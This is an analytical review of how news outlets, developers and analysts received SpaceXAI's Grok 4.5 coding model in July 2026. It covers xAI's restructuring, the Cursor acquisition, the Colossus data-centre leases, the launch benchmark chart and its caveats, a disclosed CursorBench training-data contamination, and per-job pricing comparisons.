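# How the press, developers and analysts received Grok 4.5

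## xAI, Cursor and the market for coding models before July 2026

Grok 4.5 is a large language model for coding and office work that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI trained it with Cursor, a San Francisco company best known for its AI code editor. Many news outlets presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, which led the market for AI coding tools. Others focused on its low price, how far it trailed the best models, or the safety record of earlier versions of Grok. SpaceXAI had been called xAI until two days before the launch, and by May several commentators had largely dismissed its prospects.

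### Coding agents and the money in them

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are "portions of text" (Fortune, 2026) and often just parts of words. Developers who build on a model pay by the token, usually at a higher rate for the text it generates than for the text they send.

A coding agent is a model running in a loop with tools. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the model requests files and writes a change, then revises the change after the surrounding software runs the project's tests and returns the errors. This cycle may repeat dozens of times. The model has to process much of the earlier material again at each step, so one request can use far more tokens than a chat would. Small differences in price, or in how many tokens a model needs to finish a job, therefore add up quickly.

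The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, a view of the project and standing instructions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their own models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. When the tasks call for an agent, the score depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can score noticeably higher or lower in a different harness.

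Reuters reporters Soni and Sophia (2026) noted in *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* that coding was among the first uses of AI for which businesses paid real money. Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025. By February 2026 its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of January, according to Anthropic (2026). The technology analyst Evans (2026) put Anthropic's total run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, and his first comment on those numbers was that agentic coding really works. OpenAI had apparently passed $30 billion, but Evans cautioned that the two companies' totals are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts its sales before paying the partners that run its models and OpenAI counts them after.

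Codex was growing too, with OpenAI reporting more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March and more than 5 million by the start of June, a fifth of them knowledge workers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) described the June announcement as an attempt to win back some attention from Anthropic. All these figures are the companies' own, published while both were courting investors, but nobody in the industry seems to have doubted that these two firms were ahead.

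Cursor had helped create this market, but the models in its widely used editor came largely from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which had competing products. The investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out that this dependence also squeezed Cursor's margins. Programmers then began to move from assistants inside the editor to agents that they could start from the terminal and leave to finish a task. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, this shift led Cursor to declare a state of emergency and prioritize training its own model. Cursor lacked the large amount of computing power that training requires, and Musk had plenty of it.

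### xAI is taken apart

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI and Google, and its main product was the Grok chatbot. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, announced that it was buying xAI, in a deal that included the social network X. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

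Co-founders were leaving xAI in early 2026. Tony Wu, who led its work on reasoning, announced his departure on 10 February, and Jimmy Ba, co-author of one of the most cited papers in the field, resigned within a day. On 12 March Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, said he had left too. Musk posted the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

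Four days later, only two of Musk's eleven co-founders were still at the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that about a dozen senior engineers had left before the latest exits. xAI had also reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office worker's job, after the project's leader quit within weeks of his appointment. By 28 March the last two co-founders had reportedly left, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

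Musk explained the departures by saying that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) was much more pessimistic. It argued that because xAI had money and chips, its trouble had to be organisational, and that "no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture" once its makers have left. The article appeared before the rebuilt company had released anything, and Grok 4.5 would be an early test of its forecast.

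Musk conceded at a conference that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and said xAI aimed to close the gap by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. He also hired two senior people from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who were to report directly to him.

### The April agreement with Cursor

On 21 April SpaceX announced a much larger deal, which allowed it to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of 2026 or, if it did not, pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the smaller sum as payment for that work rather than an investment in Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he looked forward to scaling up Composer, the company's own model, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to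 buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. Garfinkle's *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus, published in May, added a $1.5 billion fee for Cursor if the deal fell through.

SpaceX and Cursor each had something the other needed. SpaceX had the Colossus data centres in Memphis. Cursor had customers and a record of programmers' requests and design decisions, and SpaceX told investors that this record could help it improve Grok. Tunguz called the deal an option on "the distribution it couldn't retain", citing figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Use of xAI's models there rose to nearly 6 trillion tokens a week between August and November 2025, but had fallen to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, but its users can change models easily, so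 the 90 per cent fall is a fairly direct sign that developers had found something they liked better.

The $60 billion price drew scepticism. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November. In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a note subtitled "$60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis", the investment research firm PitchBook calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue.

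### Renting Colossus to a rival

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. To some, it looked as though Musk had lost interest in competing himself. Three months earlier he had been calling Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic made the deal because it was short of computing capacity, so Musk was in effect helping the company whose coding product he most needed to catch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter. Customers had been running into usage limits. On the day of the deal, Anthropic doubled the amount of work that paying Claude Code users could do in each five-hour window, according to its *Higher usage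 limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

SpaceX disclosed the full size of the deal two weeks later, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, May and June, and either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The prospectus passage, which the software developer Willison (2026) posted on his blog, shows that the agreements covered capacity at the newer Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1. At $15 billion a year, the rent equaled about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion.

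### The case that Musk was leaving the race

The news site Puck expressed the doubt most bluntly in a headline the week after the Anthropic announcement: *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* Krietzberg, the article's author, wrote that xAI "may be waving the white flag" in the contest to build the best models and becoming a company that rents out computing power for other companies' models. He cited a fall in Grok app downloads of more than half from a peak of 20 million in January, and a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174 per cent paid for Grok, against 6 per cent for ChatGPT.

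Krietzberg was milder than his headline, judging the deal "more of an A.I. pivot than a surrender", and the people he interviewed mostly agreed. Tejas Dessai, research director at the fund manager Global X, said SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working for them", but also that the race to develop models "might already be over". Jennifer Pruitt, a portfolio manager whose firm had invested in SpaceX, said the contest was also about power, infrastructure and the ability to build at scale.

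Before the prospectus came out, Krietzberg put the deal at up to "$4 million" a year, presumably a slip for billion, and the investor Cathie Wood, a long-standing supporter of Musk, guessed $5 billion to $6 billion or more. The true figure strengthened the view of SpaceX as a landlord. Morningstar argued to shareholders in *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure as a cash cow* that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent Grok's servers to.

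The download figures are weak evidence of whether xAI could build a coding model that companies would pay for. They cover a consumer chatbot, and they start from an abnormal month, January, when Grok let users digitally undress people in photographs. The OpenRouter collapse is more relevant because it concerns developers, but it measures the appeal of models already on sale. The lease shows that SpaceX had a very large amount of computing power to spare. It doesn't show that SpaceX had stopped training models, and there was evidence at the time that it was still training them.

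Musk said in May that he was content to lease Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved training to Colossus 2. Willison (2026) recorded the remark in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* the day after the announcement. Musk added that he could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, which Willison called a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. According to the prospectus, a model called Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. xAI also launched Grok Build, its own coding agent for the terminal, that month, which suggests that it was not leaving the business.

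On 25 May, Musk posted that a new Grok model, V9-Medium, had finished its main training, with "a lot of Cursor data" added afterwards. He gave its size as 1.5T, meaning 1.5 trillion parameters, or learned numerical values. He said fine-tuning was under way and release was "2 to 3 weeks" off, which meant by mid-June, but no release came by then. *xAI Is Dead. Long Live SpaceXAI* (Pearl, 2026) reproduced the post.

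### June and the first week of July

SpaceX's shares began trading in June. The company raised $85.7 billion, according to Bowden (2026), in *SpaceX Plans to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60B*, and its market value passed $2 trillion. SpaceX had told investors that its products could in theory address a $28.5 trillion market, and Morningstar calculated that AI accounted for 93 per cent of it. Because its pitch to investors relied so heavily on AI, SpaceX needed a competitive model for business customers.

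On 16 June, days after the flotation, SpaceX said that it would go ahead and buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. The price was about 5 per cent of SpaceX's value in April but little more than 2 per cent by June, because SpaceX's value had risen. Under the new terms, SpaceX would owe $10 billion if the deal collapsed in certain circumstances, or $4 billion if competition law stopped it. It expected to complete the purchase between July and September. Soni and Sophia put Cursor's annualised revenue from business customers at roughly $2.6 billion. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, told them that Cursor lacked the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic but had built "very impressive coding models relative to cost".

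SpaceX also said that day that it would "soon" release a model in Cursor and Grok Build that the two companies had been training together for several months. Another analyst, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, thought SpaceX could take back the computing capacity it had rented out if use of Grok and Cursor grew enough. For the foreseeable future, he expected it to keep supplying Anthropic and Google, which had since signed its own lease.

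A private test of the new model, now called Grok 4.5, followed in late June. On 6 July xAI became SpaceXAI. SpaceX had already used that name in its April post about Cursor, which Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced. Pearl welcomed the change mainly because he would no longer have to explain what xAI was.

Grok 4.5 faced strong competition when it came out on 8 July. Anthropic's best generally available model was Claude Fable 5, which ranked above the Claude Opus models that had been the usual standard for demanding coding work. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on wide release the next day, in versions ranging from the powerful Sol to the cheap Luna.

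## What SpaceXAI and Cursor claimed for Grok 4.5, and what it cost

SpaceXAI and Cursor each published a launch post on 8 July, and most later assessments of Grok 4.5 tested a claim from those posts. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) called the model the company's strongest ever and said that it beat "comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks while using about half as many tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gave more detail about the training data. Both companies listed the price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

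### How the companies trained it

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the chips were part of the same computing capacity the company was leasing to Anthropic and Google.

The model's most distinctive feature was its training on data from Cursor, trillions of tokens recording how programmers and coding agents had worked together on software. Cursor wrote in its forum announcement, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, that the partners first pretrained a new mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token, and then continued training it on Cursor's data. That matches Musk's description of V9-Medium in May, though neither launch post used that name or gave the number of parameters.

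SpaceXAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It used hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering, and graded the attempts with automatic checks or other models. A single attempt could run for hours while training continued.

A model learns little from tasks it can already solve, so Cursor needed problems that even the best models failed. Its engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the answer, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment where Grok would practise. Cursor said some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Outsiders could not check that claim, but the method explains why both companies marketed Grok 4.5 more as a model for long agent jobs than as a chatbot.

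Cursor also used a broader training mix than it had for Composer 2.5, its previous coding model, adding research papers and other office and scientific material. SpaceXAI advertised Grok's Excel models and PowerPoint diagrams, and on launch day it said the model ranked first on a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. By the next day, SpaceXAI had deleted that claim from its post without explanation.

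### The launch chart

SpaceXAI published scores on four tests at launch. When it revised the post, it added a fifth test, SWE Marathon, and scores for the older Opus 4.7. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, with the Claude models and GPT-5.5 at their highest effort settings.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 55.75 | 40.12 | 64.31 | 66.1 | – |
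| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53 | 59 | – | 67 | 70 | 44 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 | – |
| SWE Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 80.4 | 62.1 |
| SWE Marathon | 29.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 | – | 24.0 | – |

Claude Fable 5 led every test except SWE Marathon. Grok beat Opus 4.8 on two of the original four tests and lost on the other two, and its win on SWE Marathon put it ahead three to two. Grok beat GPT-5.5 only on SWE Bench Pro, in which models make changes to real software projects. On Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, the top three models scored within a point of one another.

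Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by six points on DeepSWE 1.0, where each model ran in its own maker's harness. It lost to Opus 4.8 by six points on version 1.1, where Datacurve, the benchmark's creator, ran every model in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Grok's score fell nine points between versions, while Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each gained about three or four points.

Grok may therefore have depended more than its rivals on its own software, but the version of the test changed along with the harness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness. A company choosing between finished products might reasonably care more about version 1.0, while a developer who wants to put Grok into their own harness would learn more from version 1.1.

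*Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, took the gap as a reason to distrust all of SpaceXAI's charts, partly because the headline numbers came from "the maker's own harnesses". That seems too harsh. SpaceXAI had printed the unflattering 53 per cent in the same post, and the revised version said that "AA", presumably the testing firm Artificial Analysis, had run version 1.0. Still, readers saw the bars for version 1.0 first.

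SpaceXAI said in its revision that it had taken rivals' scores from the developers' own reports or from benchmark leaderboards. Cursor also used self-reported scores for other companies' models on SWE Bench Pro and Terminal Bench, but ran GPT-5.5 itself on a multilingual test. Companies don't all set up a benchmark the same way, so a lead of a point or less, like Grok's over Opus 4.7 on SWE Bench Pro, means very little.

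The chart did not include GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already shown the model to a small group of partners, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* claimed a new record for it on Terminal Bench 2.1. The omission was defensible on 8 July, when most customers could not yet use GPT-5.6, but most could by the following day.

### Musk's comparison with Claude Opus

Musk described Grok 4.5 on X as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus was by then no longer Anthropic's top family, and Axios reported that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. Musk said he expected to overtake those models soon.

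"Opus-class" also left open which Opus he meant. According to Handy AI, the internal assessment was that Grok 4.5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.7 but much faster. SpaceXAI's own figures best support the comparison with Opus 4.7. Grok scored higher than Opus 4.7 on all four tests for which the company gave both scores, narrowly on SWE Bench Pro and by 22 points on DeepSWE 1.0. It beat Opus 4.8 on some tests but not on others. SpaceXAI added the Opus 4.7 scores only in the revision, so readers on launch day could not compare the two models' scores.

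### The missing CursorBench score

Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of its launch results for Grok 4.5. The research group Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as ambiguous jobs spanning several files, taken from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor explained in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into Grok's training data, which gave the model an advantage. "The exact impact is unclear," Cursor wrote. It said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

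Researchers call this contamination. A model trained on a codebase may find things in it without searching, and if the snapshot is recent enough, the model may even have been trained on the finished version of a change that a task requires. Cursor did not say whether that had happened.

Cursor left the CursorBench score out of its launch post, but a figure of 66.7 per cent circulated on X. The figure did come from Cursor. By late July, its public leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2 listed Grok 4.5 with 66.7 per cent at high effort, 65.4 at medium and 63.5 at low. Each entry had an asterisk, and a note underneath repeated the warning about the training data, so anyone who quoted the number alone left out an important caveat. Somewhat confusingly, the chart caption on a Cursor product page, *Presentamos Grok 4.5*, still named CursorBench among the results.

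Handy AI quoted the footnote on 9 July and credited Cursor for disclosing the accident, but also wrote that the training set had "memorized the answers" and that Cursor had retired the whole test. Cursor had admitted to neither. The footnote was about a copy of Cursor's code and did not mention leaked solutions, and Cursor kept using CursorBench for every other model.

It is hard to tell how much the snapshot helped. Grok scored 66.7 per cent, more than four points above Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, although it had trailed Opus 4.8 on both SWE Bench Pro and the common-harness version of DeepSWE. Contamination could explain the reversal, but so could months of legitimate training on Cursor sessions, which would help the model in Cursor's editor whatever code it was working on.

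Cursor's later results hint that contamination may have raised Grok 4.5's score. On CursorBench 3.2, Grok 4.5 tied with Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, when both ran at high effort. By November, Cursor had replaced that version with CursorBench 4.0 and no longer listed Grok 4.5. Its successor, Grok 4.6, which should have been free of the snapshot, scored 40.4 per cent at high effort, against 44.7 for Opus 5. However, version 4.0 has longer and harder tasks, so Grok's drop relative to Opus 5 may have had nothing to do with contamination.

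### What a job costs

Grok's price was easier to verify than its rank. A coding agent might send a model 1 million tokens across many requests during a job, and the model might generate 100,000 tokens in reply. Axios gave the prices of Opus 4.8 and Luna in its launch story, Willison quoted Sol's price from OpenAI's announcement, and Zed, which makes a code editor that competes with Cursor, listed Anthropic's price for Fable 5.

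| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $1.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 | $2.60 |
| Grok 4.5, requests of 200,000 tokens or more | $4 / $12 | $5.20 |
| Grok 4.5 Fast | $4 / $18 | $5.80 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $8.00 |
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $15.00 |

At the standard rate, Grok cost about a third as much as Opus 4.8 and about a sixth as much as Fable 5. Luna was even cheaper, so Grok was never the cheapest model from a leading American company.

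The higher rate for long requests is easy to miss. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5*, the model's price page, prominently shows $2 and $6 and says only that different rates apply above 200,000 tokens. Handy AI gave those rates as $4 and $12. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to SpaceXAI's documentation, reported that the company clarified on 14 July that the higher rate covers every token in a long request, including the first 200,000. A prompt of 190,000 tokens therefore costs 38 cents, and one of 210,000 costs 84 cents.

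An agent working on a large project can exceed that threshold, because it keeps adding files and test results to the material it sends. If every request in the example were that long, Grok's saving over Opus 4.8 would shrink from 65 per cent to 31 per cent. Anthropic charges no extra for long requests to Opus 4.8, according to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, and at that length the same job would cost $13.00 with Sol.

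Caching lowers the price, because model companies store the text that an agent sends repeatedly and charge less for rereading it. Handy AI complained that Grok's discount was poor, since cached text cost 25 per cent of the normal input price when competitors charged 10 per cent or less. In dollars, though, Grok and Opus 4.8 both charged $0.50 per million cached tokens at launch. If 900,000 of the million input tokens in the example came from the cache, the job would cost $1.25 with Grok and about $3.58 with Opus 4.8, counting Anthropic's fee for storing the new text. Grok would still cost roughly a third as much as Opus. The gap narrows when the model writes little. With only 10,000 tokens of output, Grok would cost just over half as much. SpaceXAI's price page now lists cached text at $0.30 per million tokens, apparently a later cut, which Cursor had not matched by November.

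Cursor charged twice the standard input price and three times the standard output price for fast mode, but did not say in its launch post how much faster this mode was. SpaceXAI said the standard model ran at 80 tokens a second.

These calculations don't account for models needing different numbers of tokens to do the same work, a difference SpaceXAI emphasized heavily. The company said that on SWE Bench Pro, Grok generated an average of 15,954 tokens per task and Opus 4.8 generated 67,020, or 4.2 times as many. If Opus also needed 4.2 times the output in the example, with the input unchanged, its bill would rise from $7.50 to $15.50 and Grok would cost a sixth as much.

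The comparison with Opus 4.8 favored Grok, however, because SpaceXAI ran Opus at its maximum setting, where it uses tokens least efficiently. On CursorBench, Opus generated 71,411 tokens per task at that setting but 33,548 at one setting above medium, for a score about four points lower. Cursor's own leaderboard also contradicts the broader claim that Grok had twice the token efficiency of comparable leading models and took under half as many steps. Grok at high effort averaged 19,521 tokens and 33 steps, while GPT-5.5, at the setting SpaceXAI used in its chart, averaged 17,534 tokens and 32 steps. Of the three main rivals in the chart, only Fable 5 took more than twice as many steps as Grok. The companies may have had other tests in mind, but Cursor kept the claim about steps on its model page, *Grok 4.5* (2026), without naming any.

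The leaderboard does support the claim that Grok was cheap to use. It cost an average of $1.51 per task at high effort, against $2.85 for GPT-5.5, $5.77 for Opus 4.8 and $17.32 for Fable 5, all at the settings in the launch chart. Luna has a lower list price than Grok but cost $1.97 per task at its maximum setting, because it generated nearly 88,000 tokens per task. It also scored lower than Grok. Grok's familiarity with Cursor's code may have reduced the searching it needed to do, so it could cost more to use on unfamiliar code.

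SpaceXAI's favourite statistic, the 4.2-fold saving, applied only to the text that Grok wrote. At $6 per million, the 19,521 tokens it wrote cost about 12 cents, so nearly all of the $1.51 must have paid for text that it read.

Many people who tried Grok 4.5 in July did not pay those prices. SpaceXAI offered free use in Grok Build for a limited time, and Cursor included the model in its subscriptions with a doubled allowance until 15 July, later extended to 21 July. On Cursor's forum, Johnny_Lee1 (2026), in *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*, asked which allowance the model used. The answer was that it drew on the allowance for Cursor's own models, and used it up faster than standard Composer 2.5 but more slowly than the fast version of Composer, which was the default.

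On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, to $0.20 and $1.20, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The job in the example then cost 32 cents with Luna, about an eighth of what it cost with Grok. Three weeks later OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 and $20 in a promotion, according to a price table on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). This lowered the cost of the job with Sol from $8.00 to $6.00. Cursor's price list in November still had Grok 4.5 at $2 and $6, the same as the standard rates for Grok 4.6 and 4.7.

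## How English-language news outlets reported the launch

Reporters had only a few hours to judge Grok 4.5, and most of what they knew came from the two launch posts and Musk's remarks on X. Gizmodo had published Dellinger's assessment, *New Name, New Grok* (2026), by 4.45 pm New York time on 8 July. SiliconANGLE published Mike Wheatley's *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) less than three hours later.

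In an afternoon, a reporter could establish that the model was on sale, where people could use it and what it cost per token. SpaceXAI's chart also showed where Grok trailed. But a reporter could not learn in that time whether the model could navigate an unfamiliar codebase, or what a team would pay for a month of work. Even the early praise came from Musk's own companies. He said he was widening access because of good feedback from a private test at SpaceX and Tesla, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*.

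Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) came closest to showing the model at work. It described an interactive solar system that Grok had built from a single prompt, though the example apparently came from SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) and Techzine's *Grok 4.5 challenges the coding frontier* soon provided better evidence by citing results from Artificial Analysis, which The Decoder added the day after it first published its article.

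### The rivalry with Anthropic and OpenAI

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceXAI Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Enterprise-Focused Grok 4.5* stated the rivalry most plainly, in both its headline and its first paragraph. The article gave no price or benchmark score and based its case on SpaceXAI's strategy. The new model was meant for law, finance and cybersecurity as well as programming, and SpaceXAI was reportedly pursuing banks and investment firms. The article gave a fair account of SpaceXAI's aims but very little information about whether Grok 4.5 was good enough to achieve them.

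Much of this version of the story probably began with a Bloomberg report by Carmen Arroyo. The Next Web's *Musk's SpaceXAI ships 'Opus-class' Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* credited Bloomberg with the points about legal work, financial work and cybersecurity. It then described Musk's admission that his AI unit had fallen behind on coding, and the rebuilding of the team that followed. The MIT Sloan article made the same points without naming a source, so the two articles are weak evidence that several newsrooms reached the same conclusion independently.

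This framing also predated Grok 4.5. In May, The Star's *Musk's xAI unveils first coding agent in bid to rival Anthropic* (2026) had presented Grok Build as an attempt to catch up with Claude. Reporters cover many AI launches this way, regardless of the company. In November 2025, Reuters' *Anthropic bolsters AI model Claude's coding, agentic abilities with Opus 4.5* (2025) described Anthropic as racing against OpenAI and other rivals. Reporters would probably have written similar headlines about a weaker Grok.

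Musk himself compared Grok 4.5 to a rival by calling it "Opus-class", and several outlets repeated the phrase. Singh (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, listed the quotation for Reuters among other facts, including a few prices, without saying whether Musk was right. PYMNTS also quoted him, but added an estimate that the Grok app had lost 28 per cent of its average daily users since April. Quartz opened with the price, then quoted Musk and drew the rest of its report largely from Reuters, Axios and Bloomberg.

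According to the newsletter Latent Space, Musk made the narrower comparison with Opus 4.7 later, while stressing Grok 4.5's usefulness to engineers at Tesla and SpaceX over its benchmark scores. Reports that quoted only his first remark therefore gave the broader claim, while SiliconANGLE included both.

Martin Peers, writing in The Information, used the narrower comparison and thought SpaceX was "late to the party" with a coding model, as it had been a week earlier with a tool for building telephone agents. He also thought the two releases showed that the company was still trying to build an ordinary AI business and not just renting out its computers. This was probably the most useful point in the early coverage for readers who remembered the Anthropic lease and the talk of a white flag in May, and it didn't depend on how good the model was. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok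 4.5* (2026) drew the same conclusion, calling the model SpaceXAI's "first volley in the model wars".

Other outlets said little about competition. Engadget did not mention Anthropic or the "Opus-class" remark, and mainly reported the release, the price and where to find the model. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, says model most capable for coding, office work* restated the company's announcement, including its first place on Harvey's legal benchmark, a claim SpaceXAI had removed from its post by the following day. In a Canadian magazine for lawyers, the headline of So (2026), *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*, presented a coding model with some legal uses as a legal model.

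The press often presented Grok 4.5 as Musk's answer to Anthropic and OpenAI, but the outlets that did so most directly were generally writing about his business strategy. Those that examined the scores most closely were more reserved. Axios published a cautious launch story and did not fully take up the comeback theme until August, after a newer model, Grok 4.6, had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's main index. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) then placed Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg back among AI's "elite ranks".

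### How the choice of rival shaped the verdict

A new model can look cheap, expensive, advanced or dated depending on the models beside it. The launch reports made quite different choices.

| Report | Compared on performance with | Compared on price with |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, for Reuters | Opus, in Musk's words only | Opus 4.8, Luna |
| Axios | Opus 4.8, rivals' latest models | Opus 4.8, Luna |
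| Quartz | Rivals' latest models | Opus 4.8, Luna |
| The Next Web | Opus 4.8, rivals' latest models | Opus 4.8, Luna |
| Engadget | No named model | Sol, Luna |
| Constellation Research | Opus 4.8 | None |
| SiliconANGLE | Opus 4.7, in Musk's words | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5, Sol, Luna |
| Dellinger, for Gizmodo | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| The Decoder | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, GLM 5.2 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, Fable 5 |
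| Techzine | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 | Fable 5, GLM 5.2 |

GLM 5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Sonnet 5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models. None of the ten reports describes its author trying Grok 4.5.

Axios concluded that Grok could be a serious and cheaper option for businesses even though it trailed its competitors' best models. The claim that it trailed them was sound for Claude Fable 5, which had beaten Grok on all four tests in the original chart. The chart left out GPT-5.6, so the claim was more of an expectation for that model.

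Other outlets changed Axios' judgment when they repeated it. Axios had written that SpaceXAI claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the largest and latest. The Next Web wrote that the company "concedes limits", treating the absence of a claim as an admission. Quartz went further and reported, citing Axios, that Grok did not outperform the newest models from either rival. Axios hadn't tested this, though it may well have been true.

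Dellinger reached a harsher verdict from much the same evidence. He wrote that Grok seemed to trail both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on most major benchmarks and was about level with Opus 4.8, which was already "a couple of months old". He added that GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's flagship. His article, subtitled "Good luck with that", was as much about how Grok's history of abusive images would affect SpaceX's reputation as about the new model.

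His reading of the chart was mostly right but slightly harsh on Grok. One of GPT-5.5's leads was only a tenth of a point. Grok was "on par" with Opus 4.8 only on average, since the two models were more than four points apart on each of the original tests.

Being level with Opus 4.8, a rival's model from a couple of months earlier, is a reasonable measure of how far behind Musk still was. But a company that had been content with Opus 4.8 in June had no reason to mind its age in July, and would have cared much more that Grok cost less. Constellation Research also put Grok on a par with Opus 4.8, and treated this as proof that SpaceXAI meant to compete.

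Techzine gave a similar ranking, based on better evidence. Artificial Analysis had placed Grok 4.5 fourth for overall intelligence, behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Grok did better when the firm tested complete coding agents. Fable 5 in Claude Code led with 77, while GPT-5.5 in Codex and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build tied at 76. Techzine wrote that Musk had good reason to call the model "Opus-class", but that it could not match Fable 5 and probably would not match GPT-5.6 either.

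### Who owned Cursor, and other mistakes

The most common factual error was about Cursor. Engadget reported that SpaceXAI might still either invest $10 billion in the company or buy it for $60 billion, and that the two had "yet to reveal their decision". SpaceX had already announced its decision on 16 June, and the $10 billion was a payment for joint work, not an investment.

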